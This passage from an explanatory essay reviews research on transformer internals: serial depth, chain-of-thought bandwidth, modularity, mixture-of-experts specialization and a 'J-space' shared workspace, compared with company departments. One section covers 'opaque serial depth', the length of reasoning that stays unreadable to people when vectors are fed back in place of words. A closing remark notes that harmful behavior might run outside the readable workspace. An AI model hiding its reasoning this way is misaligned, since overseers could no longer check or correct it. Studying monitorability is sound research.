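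Other models can clearly combine facts this way, at least sometimes. *MicroLens* (2026) examines a question whose answer depends on a celebrity's country of birth, much like the question about Kahlo. In Gemma-3-4B, two methods for reading words from the residual stream ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, one at layer 25 of 34 and the other at layer 27. The model had worked out the capital before it began writing its reasoning, including the intermediate step "Australia".

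Many useful tasks also need few sequential steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited models to 32 tokens per answer and still found 68–95% accuracy on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. Each token takes a forward pass, so this isn't a strict test of a single pass, but the limit leaves little room to write out an argument.

None of these experiments covers the strongest models of 2026 working without written reasoning. If the gap does shrink with size, those models should fail less often. But that wouldn't show that extra layers caused the improvement, because larger models also have wider streams and know more facts.

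### What the written token carries

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as text and then reads back. If the model writes "Kahlo was born in Mexico", the word "Mexico" enters the next pass before layer 1, so layer 15 can look up the capital. The word is also in the form the model normally reads, which avoids the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues described. Writing a hundred tokens gives a 32-layer model up to 3,200 layers in sequence. Chen and colleagues proved that a single layer can solve their L-step task if it writes out L steps, even though L layers cannot solve it in one pass.

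This route back to the early layers is narrow. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits

compared with a nominal 65,536 bits for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. It would take almost 4,000 tokens to carry that many bits, or about 300 to carry the 4,866 bits that Kuratov and colleagues recovered from a single vector. Ordinary text carries less than 17 bits per token because much of it is predictable. Copies of a model that work together by exchanging text face the same limit.

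Seventeen bits are more than enough for a name, since picking one of 200 countries takes fewer than 8. Writing loses more information when the network is uncertain. If the network gives "Mexico" a probability of 60% and "Spain" 40%, it may write "Mexico", and the early layers in the next pass get no information that Spain was a close alternative. The network can write "probably Mexico, possibly Spain", but only if it has learned to express its uncertainty.

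The upper layers don't depend on the written token in the same way. A model saves the keys and values of every earlier token at every layer, so that attention heads can read them without computing them again. In Pythia-6.9B these amount to

32 layers × 2 × 4,096 × 16 bits ≈ 4.2 million bits per token

though much of this repeats the same information. A head in layer 25 can use them to recover the 40% for Spain if layer 20 wrote it to the stream. Layer 15 cannot. The network therefore has a wide channel from the past to its upper layers and a very narrow one from its upper layers back to the bottom.

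The saved vectors also explain why letting a model write meaningless filler before it answers doesn't help much. Each filler token adds parallel computation, but no result moves down to an earlier layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that filler cannot remove the limit on tasks whose steps must come one after another.

### Sending vectors back instead of words

Engineers can widen the return channel by feeding a vector back into the network. Coconut, a method from 2024, uses the final vector at one position as the input at the next, in place of a written token. In the example, the early layers could then receive both "Mexico" and "Spain" with their relative strengths. Looped transformers send the stream through the same layers several times. If the loop includes layers 15 to 20, layer 15 can look up the capital on the second pass. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tests looped transformers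 on chains of facts.

Another approach, called "back-attention", lets lower layers use results from higher layers at other positions, which ordinary models can't do. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that adding this mechanism substantially improved accuracy on questions with several steps. This is good evidence that the one-way flow from lower to higher layers limits ordinary models.

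However, a wider return channel doesn't remove the need for repeated passes. *Ceiling of a Task* argues that no training method can compress a truly serial task into a few written tokens or a few steps with vectors. If each lookup depends on the one before, the model has to wait for each result, no matter how many bits it can send. Alice and Bob have the same difficulty when they have one turn fewer.

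Feeding vectors back into the model also makes its reasoning harder for people to read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. An ordinary language model has to write something once it runs out of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) would classify Coconut as having high opaque depth, because it can keep computing without writing anything.

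A model's opaque depth, the upper limit on the length of its hidden computation, can depend heavily on whether people can understand the output that is fed back into it. DiffusionGemma produces text by revising a whole passage over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its opaque depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. The model may not have learned in training to use anything close to these limits.

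### Organizations can go back and ask again

A company's sales and production departments can discuss a delivery date as often as they like. Once production has heard the customer's deadline, it can recheck its schedule and work out what overtime would cost. Within one forward pass, a transformer's early layers cannot redo their computation using results from later layers.

But each exchange between the departments takes time. If each message takes a day, five questions and their answers take two working weeks. A model that writes 50 tokens per second can return a result to its first layer 50 times per second. Organizations therefore have the advantage over a single pass through a network, but not over a model that can write while it thinks, unless the result is too complicated to put into a few words.

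The delay also affects a company and a network differently. A plant manager waiting for head office may have to decide alone, but a model produces no token until its last layer has finished. If an early layer lacks a result that a later layer computes, the only possible harm is a worse answer.

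## Do trained networks divide into modules that exchange little?

A module is a set of components that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. Simon thought most complex systems have parts like this. If training gives a network modules, they might stay as separate as departments do, however wide the residual stream is. But people who call a network modular can mean any of three things:

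- Its components cluster. The connections within a group are stronger than the connections between groups. Researchers can measure this from the weights alone, by adding up how much connection strength crosses the boundaries.

- The groups specialize. Each does a different job. The usual test is to disable a group and see which abilities suffer. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, in which disabling one group damages only task A and disabling another damages only task B.

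- The groups exchange little. To show this, researchers have to measure how much one group's results change what another group does while the network is running.

Parts of a system can do different jobs and still exchange a lot of information, as a surgeon and an anesthetist do throughout an operation. They can also do the same job and exchange little, like two bakeries in the same chain. Only a lack of exchange would limit a network the way slow communication limits a company, and it is harder to measure than specialization.

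### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, looked for clusters in small networks that classify images. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link, whose strength is the size of the weight regardless of its sign. An algorithm then divided the neurons into four clusters and tried to leave as little connection strength between them as possible. The score, called n-cut, adds up the share of each cluster's connection strength that leaves the cluster:

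n-cut = share leaving cluster 1 + … + share leaving cluster 4

Dividing the score by four gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leaves the cluster. The researchers had pruned the networks by deleting the weakest 90% of the weights. In networks trained on pictures of clothing, the average share was 47%, compared with 50% after the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. It fell to 43% in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

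All of these networks were more clustered than any of their 320 shuffled versions, so the effect is real. But it is small, and a department that made nearly half of its phone calls to other departments would not be considered isolated. The effect was also unreliable. Without dropout, only one of ten networks trained on a harder set of photographs passed the same test, and five were less clustered than all of their shuffled versions. Filan and colleagues call their networks "still rather monolithic", and they have since replaced the paper with later work.

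Connection strength can also be misleading. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained small networks on a task whose two halves had nothing to exchange. Two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two only on the last two. To measure how strongly an input was connected to an output, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along each path between them and added up the products. In networks with one hidden layer, connections were clearly stronger within each half than between the halves. In networks with two or three hidden layers, they found no significant difference.

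Yet the deeper networks gave the right answer for every possible input. The measure ignores whether weights are positive or negative, so it probably counted paths between the halves that mostly canceled each other out. Strong connections between two groups therefore don't show that information passes between them. When Patil and colleagues repeatedly pruned the weakest connections and retrained the networks, the two halves did separate.

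### Specialists that share neurons

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules by function. They froze a trained network and then trained a mask, a yes-or-no choice about keeping each weight, so that the remaining weights could still do one part of the task.

In one experiment, a recurrent network (one that feeds its own state back to itself at each step) received four numbers and had to add the first pair and the second pair separately. When the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum had the opposite effect, so the network had learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues found this pattern in several kinds of network, which tended to develop specialized modules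 but did not reuse them when the same operation was needed elsewhere.

They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to both move the data to the shared module and transform it. Similarly, two offices in a company might each invent their own bookkeeping because neither can easily send its papers to the other. But the two sums were independent, so neither module needed anything from the other to get its answer right, and the separation only wasted some training.

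Functions can also be separate when no neuron belongs to only one of them. Suppose two neurons store the quantities A and B as follows:

neuron 1 = A + B

neuron 2 = A − B

Disabling either neuron damages both quantities. But adding the neurons gives 2A and subtracting them gives 2B, so a researcher can set the sum to zero, leave the difference alone, and thereby remove A without touching B. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, build on this idea by distinguishing three levels of modularity:

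- Neurons. Each function has its own neurons.

- Rotated subspaces. The functions share neurons, but a rotation of the axes gives each its own dimensions. The sum and difference above are an example, because they lie at right angles to each other.

- Linear maps. Separating the functions takes a reversible map that can also stretch and skew the space. If neuron 1 held A + B and neuron 2 held only B, no rotation would separate the two quantities completely, but subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 would recover A.

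A network that is modular at one level is also modular at every level below it in the list. Saha and colleagues tested recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, and pretrained vision and language models. In the recurrent networks, they compared the task of responding in the opposite direction from a stimulus with the task of judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They disabled each subspace in turn and scored how selective the damage was, with 0 meaning no double dissociation. They did this for networks with two common types of neuron, softplus and tanh.

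The test for the vision and language models was whether items that share a property lie close together in the subspace for that property. For the vision model Swin-Base, the measure was how many times more often an image's neighbors shared its artistic style in the style subspace than in the content subspace, and the reverse for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For the language models, the measure was the matching subspace's advantage in finding sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

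| Level | Recurrent, softplus | Recurrent, tanh | Vision: style / content | Language: grammar / meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 | 7.2 / 2.6 | 0.85 / 0.67 |
| Linear maps | 0.70 | 0.47 | 16.1 / 5.3 | 0.94 / 0.66 |

The tanh networks and the vision model showed almost no modularity in individual neurons, but quite a lot in rotated subspaces and still more under linear maps. In the softplus networks, even individual neurons were specialized. Part of the increase down the table comes from the greater flexibility of linear maps, since they include every rotation. But Saha and colleagues scored the maps on held-out data and ran controls to check that flexible maps don't create the separation by themselves.

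The evidence is strongest for the recurrent networks, because the researchers disabled subspaces and measured the effect on the task only in those networks. Their abstract also describes the vision and language results in terms of ablation, but those results come from the search for similar items. The language results show that information about grammar and meaning is separable, but not that the model processes the two separately. The language models are also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

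Modularity in the form of separate subspaces is compatible with a great deal of communication, and may even help components exchange information. If grammar and meaning occupy different dimensions, a later layer can read either one without interference from the other, or read both and combine them.

### Widening the links between two modules

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to varying the bandwidth between parts of a network. Béna and Goodman built a network from two subnetworks of 100 neurons each and showed each subnetwork a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each subnetwork therefore needed only one bit from its partner, namely whether the partner's digit was odd or even.

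The researchers varied the number of links from one in each direction to 10,000, at which point every neuron connects to every other. If p is the fraction of possible links that exist, a standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

This is 0 when all the links exist and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the last links disappear. After training, they tested how well each subnetwork could identify its own digit and its partner's digit:

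specialization = (own − partner's) / (own + partner's)

A score of 1 means a subnetwork has information only about its own digit, and 0 means it has equal information about both digits. Béna and Goodman measured the score in three ways, by retraining the last few connections, training masks, and checking which digit a subnetwork's activity varied with.

Specialization appeared only when the subnetworks were almost cut off from each other. On two of the measures, it began to rise when Q exceeded 0.49, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible links. On the mask measure it rose earlier, but only slightly until fewer than about 1,100 links remained. With 1,800 links, Q is about 0.35 and the network looks quite modular on a wiring diagram, but the subnetworks showed little or no specialization.

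This supports part of the argument from communication. Each subnetwork could have handled its own digit and sent one bit, but when the channel was wider than that, training mixed their work. However, Béna and Goodman point out that the threshold may be so extreme because the task needs so little communication, and they suggest repeating the experiment with tasks that require more. The experiment is also limited to what each part knows and does. A single training signal rewarded both subnetworks for the same answer, so the results don't show whether a wider channel would reconcile parts with different goals.

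A narrow channel doesn't always produce specialists. In a follow-up, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that specialization disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because either digit then usually predicted the other. When both subnetworks received both digits as input, they specialized less, and their size mattered most. They divided the work when neither had enough neurons to recognize both digits. A transformer is probably closer to this shared-input case, since all the components in a layer read the same residual stream at each position.

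Researchers can also encourage modules by making connections expensive. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, placed the neurons of small game-playing networks on a plane and penalized long connections during training. They measured a module's isolation as

isolation = internal weight / (internal weight + weight crossing the boundary)

In games where an agent had to avoid moving obstacles, a strong penalty produced separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement with no connections between them, but it also moderately reduced the agent's success. In another game, the agent had to go to the correct key out of two. However strong the penalty, both modules kept using the information about which key was correct, because neither could choose a direction without it.

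### A map of possible channels

These networks are tiny, and most of them have no residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) examines whole language models, the largest of which is Pythia-6.9B. The map covers every pair of components in which one can write to the stream before the other reads it. GPT-2 Small has about 630 million such pairs and Pythia-6.9B has about 130 billion. Each pair gets a coupling coefficient, C. Merullo and colleagues used a composition score for attention heads, and C extends that score to neurons and other components. C is 0 if the reader picks up nothing from the directions the writer uses, and 1 if both use the same single direction.

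If the two components pointed in random directions, the average of C² would be 1/d in a stream with d dimensions, as it is for the overlap between random features. In GPT-2 Small, C would typically be about 0.036. Wang calculates how many standard deviations each pair lies from this chance level.

Before training, most heads read from another head's directions about as much as chance would predict. Only 2 to 3% of head pairs are more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many are that far below. After training, 70 to 89% of pairs fall outside that range, depending on the model, with some heads reading from another's directions much more than chance would predict and others much less.

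The pattern depends on how a head uses the information. In GPT-2 Small, when a head uses another head's output as a key, which helps determine the positions it attends to, 55% of pairs are above the range and 34% below. When it copies the output onward, 25% are above and 65% below. In the Pythia models that Wang followed through training, strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps, but unusually weak ones developed only later. So training closes off some of the channels that a shared stream makes possible. The reason might be that this reduces interference, but Wang leaves that open.

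To look for groups of attention heads, Wang kept only the connections that were exceptionally strong compared with others of the same type and distance apart. In GPT-2 Small, this left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections among 144 heads. A standard algorithm then divided the heads into five groups. Each group spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the groups don't resemble successive stages on an assembly line.

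One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next, which helps a model continue a repeated passage. Wang tested this ability with a string of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The measure is how much better the model predicts the second version:

copying gain = average loss on the first version − average loss on the copy

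Wang then froze the output of all 30 heads at their average values, which removed 94.7% of the copying gain. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9%. Freezing just the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so other members of the community contribute too.

This is good evidence that the heads in one community cluster and specialize. The result is surprising because Merullo and colleagues got mostly noise when they scored whole heads in the same model. The difference may be that Wang compared each pair only with similar pairs. But Wang tested only copying, so nobody knows whether the other four communities also have distinct functions.

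The map also doesn't establish that the communities exchange little. It shows which channels the weights permit, which Wang explicitly distinguishes from the traffic through them on a given text. The strength of a coupling may not reflect how much it is used or how important its messages are. The models are small and old by current standards, so current ones may be organized differently.

Another of Wang's experiments suggests that many components depend on the same part of the stream. Wang added up the couplings of all the heads, together with the matrices that translate tokens into vectors and back, to find the directions they use most. From the top ten, Wang picked the two most closely tied to a token's position in the text. Deleting these two, out of 4,096 dimensions in Pythia-6.9B, removed 89.5% of the model's copying gain, while deleting two random dimensions removed 0.2%.

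However, the model also became far worse at ordinary text. Its loss rose by 8.6, so the probability it gave to the correct next token typically fell by a factor of more than 5,000. The two dimensions therefore carry much more than a signal for copying. The deletion was more selective in GPT-2 Small, where it removed 92.3% of the copying gain and reduced the probability of the correct token by a factor of about five. If many components rely on two shared dimensions, a fault in those dimensions affects all of them, much as a switchboard fault affects every department that uses it.

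### Experts as departments

Every network described so far uses all of its components for each input. Many current language models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces one large MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. Mistral Small 4 has 128 experts and uses four per token, according to its developer, Mistral. If the router chooses separately in each layer, each choice is among about 10.7 million possible sets of four. The larger Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters for each token (Mistral, 2026), or about 5%.

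A company also sends each job to a few people who know about it, so experts look like the closest thing a transformer has to departments. Whether they specialize in subjects, as departments do, is disputed. *RouterInterp* (2026) compares how often an expert receives text from a given source with how common that source is overall:

preference = share of the expert's tokens from the source / source's share of all tokens

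A preference of 1 means that the expert receives text from that source as often as expected by chance. Most preferences were close to 1. An earlier study of Mixtral, another of Mistral's models, also found that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* considers the possibility that each expert covers many small, unrelated subjects, which would look like no specialization when the categories are broad.

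*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), by contrast, reports that text from different domains tends to activate clearly different sets of experts. But it attributes this to geometry, because the router sends similar vectors to similar experts. The resulting divisions often make little sense to people. When different models solved the same math question, their patterns of active experts differed as much as the patterns for entirely different questions.

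The size of the unit studied seems to explain some of the disagreement. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports clear roles for very small experts, which each read one direction and write one, and supports this with interventions that change the model's output. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds neurons that specialize in one domain inside experts that handle several, although some experts contain disproportionately many of these neurons. The answer can also depend on whether researchers examine an expert's inputs or its outputs. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore scores both the tokens that the router sends to an expert and the words that the expert's output makes more likely.

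Competition for inputs may matter more than separate wiring in producing specialized modules. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) found that forcing a network's weights into clusters reduced accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. Training groups of neurons to compete for inputs made the groups specialize with almost no loss of accuracy.

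Even a specialized expert isn't cut off from the others, because it writes to the shared residual stream, which any later component can read. Attention heads can also carry its results to tokens that the router sent to different experts. But an expert that the router doesn't select for a token contributes nothing at that point, even if its knowledge would have been useful, much as a company may never ask the one employee who knows the answer.

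Training adjusts an expert only on the tokens it processes, so experts can come to store different information, much as a legal department and a sales department know different things. But unlike those departments, the experts are all trained on the same loss. These studies examine which inputs an expert receives and what it contributes to the output, and none of their results shows that an expert favors one outcome over another. If a network did contain conflicting influences, such as the shards of shard theory, each could be spread over many experts, in which case dividing the network by expert would not reveal it.

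## How much of a network's processing is available to all its parts?

Later components can read what an expert adds to the residual stream, but only a few may respond to it, just as most people on a company mailing list may delete a message unread. We therefore can't tell how much information the parts of a network share from the width of the channel alone.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most direct evidence on this question in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a small set, which they call the J-space, that many components use.

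### A theory about sharing in the brain

The idea for the study came from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that, in this theory, the brain has specialized processors, such as those for vision or movement, which work quickly, in parallel and largely independently. To let them cooperate on an unfamiliar task, the brain selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them through a shared workspace. The workspace can hold little information, so most processing happens outside it.

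Global workspace theory is best known as an account of consciousness, but researchers can test its claims about capacity and sharing without settling whether that account is right. A transformer's design doesn't reserve part of the residual stream for a workspace, so if a model has one, training must have produced it.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched for vectors that make the model more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps.

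1. Measure the effect of a small change. The researchers take the residual stream at one layer and position, and calculate how a tiny change there would alter the final layer's stream at that position and all later ones. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.

2. Average over many texts. In one text, a vector might make "Paris" more likely only because the text happens to ask for a capital. Averaging over 1,000 texts keeps the effects that the vector has in general.

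3. Translate into words. The researchers multiply the result by W_U, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final stream into a score for each token.

Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation for one layer is

J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at position t), for t′ ≥ t

token scores = W_U × J × stream

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector at each layer. The highest-scoring tokens are those the model is most ready to output, whether or not it does. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though the model wrote only the sentence.

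The J-space is the set of positively weighted sums of a few token vectors, usually no more than 25. It is not a reserved set of dimensions, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the token vectors together can reach every direction in the stream.

An average derivative approximates the layers in between as linear, which Hewitt's objection gives us reason to distrust. The researchers therefore tested the lens by changing the stream. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new vector 70% of the time.

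The researchers also tested whether the J-space affects answers more than the rest of the stream does. For 90 two-step questions, they estimated the vector for the intermediate answer without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from altering the J-space.

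### How much fits into the J-space?

To count the active token vectors, Gurnee and colleagues tried to rebuild the stream at a given position by adding one token vector after another. They stopped when the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. The count was close to zero in the first third of the layers, then rose to about 25 in the typical case and stayed there until shortly before the output. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions explained.

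Several of the 25 vectors can relate to the same idea. After the model had read the single word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many of those words were present at each comma. A word counted as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in any of the layers where the J-space was active.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present, however long the list became. At a single layer, the number was one or two. When all the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The model was probably representing the category rather than remembering the individual words. When a list switched from animals to colors, one color displaced most of the animals.

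Six unrelated words from a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 100 bits to specify, which is about the information in eight seconds of ordinary conversation. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has a nominal capacity more than 600 times as large. The 100 bits exclude how strongly each vector is active and everything the lens cannot identify, so the true figure is higher. The network also updates these contents with every token. Still, the widely shared part of a stream may be much closer to the bandwidth of speech than the whole stream is.

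Capacity also depends on what the model is doing. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, both appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When it had to think about fruit and solve an arithmetic problem, the two rarely appeared together. When one was present, the other was also present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The arithmetic answer reached the top of the readout in 72% of trials, down from 95% when arithmetic was the only task. Interference between overlapping features may contribute to such limits, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

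### Do many components use it?

The best test of sharing is to change one vector and see whether several computations respond. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" while a model processed prompts asking for the country's capital, language or continent. The same change produced the right answer for China each time. The paper points out that if the network kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the change would have affected at most one answer.

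The full results give strong evidence of wide sharing for some concepts and none for others. In 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed as expected in 76 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases, but number swaps never worked at the normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form that the lens doesn't match.

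The network's weights provide another kind of evidence. For a vector v of length 1, Gurnee and colleagues define the gain of an MLP layer as

gain = ‖MLP(v)‖ / typical ‖MLP(random vector)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. In the layers where the J-space is active, the gain for token vectors rises to about 10. For the directions in which individual neurons write, it stays near 1. This measure sends each vector through the layer alone, so the effect could be different in a crowded stream.

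A few very responsive neurons could produce strong amplification, so the researchers also tested how widely neurons were involved. For each neuron, they looked for the vector that best matched its weights, choosing from equal numbers of token vectors and neuron directions. A token vector was the best match for 60 to 65% of neurons, a modest preference compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the early layers, the figure was 15%. Anthropic reports in its summary that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones, so the apparent size of the effect depends heavily on the measure.

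To find out how J-space content moves between token positions, the researchers picked out the 1% of attention heads that copy token vectors most strongly and accurately. They then switched these heads off and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers:

- At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 tokens in the readout stayed there, compared with 86% for the random heads.

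- The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2%.

- In another test, the researchers added a word's vector to the stream while the model read a question, then asked the model which thought it had detected. It normally named the word in 54% of trials. Without the relaying heads it did so in 9%, while removing random heads caused no drop.

A small group of heads therefore handles much of the transfer of these representations. But these heads affect predictions on ordinary text very little, which suggests that most next-token prediction doesn't depend on them.

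### What still works without the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to suppress the J-space as a whole. At each position, they removed the ten most active token vectors, except those for words the model was about to output. They varied the strength of the intervention by changing the range of layers it covered.

The intact model answered two-step questions almost perfectly, but under the heaviest removal its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Intact models can fail at such questions because the first answer arrives too late or in the wrong form, but here the researchers had removed that answer. The model's summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets also became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It still wrote fluent text, and it could judge whether a review was positive, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

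Removing the J-space did much less damage on school math problems when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The written steps can hold intermediate results that would otherwise have to stay in the J-space.

Most of the tasks on which performance survived let the model choose from a few options or copy from a text, while many of those on which it fell required the model to write its own answer. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how easily an intervention disrupts open-ended answers. For example, removal hurt performance on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge without answer options, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions survived.

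A more targeted experiment avoids much of this problem because all its tasks depend on the same information. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one:

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
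| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every type of task. But when that name was swapped for another language's, the output changed to match only in tasks that required naming the language or reasoning from it. The components that continue a Spanish text must therefore get the information elsewhere, even though the word "Spanish" is available to them.

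Information can also enter the J-space when a task requires it. The model has to track how many characters a line contains to break it at the right place, but the lens showed no such count while the model was simply continuing a text. When answering a question required the count, or the first letter of the count written as a word, the number appeared in the lens, and changing it changed the answer.

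### What the lens can miss

The lens works only for concepts that are single tokens, so it shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried a related method that gives whole words their own vectors, and it found long words about as reliably as short ones, so the network's shared representations probably extend beyond what the original lens detects. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they fit together, so it can list "John", "Mary" and "drink" but not show who gave the drink to whom. When it finds nothing in the first third of the layers, either those layers hold no concepts the model could report, or they hold such concepts in a form the lens misreads.

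The capacity figures also depend on the method. The figure of 25 is the number of token vectors that did better than random directions, while the figure of six is the number of words above a chosen rank, pooled across layers. Neither is a general limit on how many facts the network can use.

The researchers don't show that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules, which is the biggest gap for the comparison with organizations. In global workspace theory, specialized modules need a workspace because they are otherwise cut off from each other. In a transformer, two components may exchange a lot of information that never enters the J-space. Most of the residual stream's variance could therefore come from messages that each pass between only a few components, and so are neither widely shared nor isolated.

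### Responses from other researchers

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, see close parallels in limited capacity, broad connections and the use of one representation for many tasks, but they also raise several doubts.

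In the brain, a strong enough stimulus sets off a sudden, widespread response, while a slightly weaker one fades away. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition, and their first draft noted that Anthropic's study had not shown anything similar. Anthropic's researchers then blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". The early layers reflected the blend in proportion, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the stream settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this suggests the system has limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

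They also find 25 concepts surprisingly many, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. They suggest that many of the 25 describe the same object or scene, so the contents may amount to one "state of mind". The word-list results support this suggestion. They add that the brain's workspace probably relies on specialized neurons and sustains its activity through feedback loops, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network and has no loop within a forward pass.

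They wonder whether a partitioned model could contain two J-spaces that occasionally disagree, like the two hemispheres of a brain after a surgeon has cut the connection between them. Such a model would be much more like a company with separate departments than Sonnet 4.5 is.

Dehaene and Naccache exchanged ideas with Anthropic's team while writing their commentary, so it isn't an independent check of the data. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, went further and replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, which is valuable because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's weights. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study consciousness and moral status in AI systems, wrote the remaining commentary.

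### A workspace is not a head office

A company's leadership also deals with few matters at a time, while most of the work goes on without it. In Garicano's theory, workers refer only rare problems to their managers. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5 continues a Spanish passage without relying on the word "Spanish" in its J-space, but needs that word to answer an unusual question about the language. The model also keeps arithmetic and fruit apart, much like a company that attends to its goals one at a time.

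A director makes decisions and may have interests of their own, whereas the J-space is a set of vectors read by the components that do the computing. It has no authority over those components, and they don't necessarily use its contents.

Information outside the J-space is also less isolated than information that never reaches a director. If a plant manager doesn't report a problem, head office may have no way to learn about it. But the character count is in the stream even when the lens doesn't show it. The components that break lines use it directly, much as two departments might share a database that the director never opens.

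A network also keeps a much better record of its earlier processing than a director does. When a word drops out of the J-space, attention heads can still retrieve what earlier layers computed at that word's position, whereas a director may forget the details of one matter after moving on to the next.

In a company, routine work that leaders don't notice can follow a department's own targets. In a network, the same training shapes both routine processing and the J-space, but they can still produce inconsistent results. With the "French" vector in place, Sonnet 4.5 named the language as French when asked but continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues caution that harmful behavior might also run without the J-space if training had reinforced it enough. A wide channel would then connect that behavior to the rest of the network without making it respond to what the other parts had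 computed.

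## Does better communication between parts give them a single goal?

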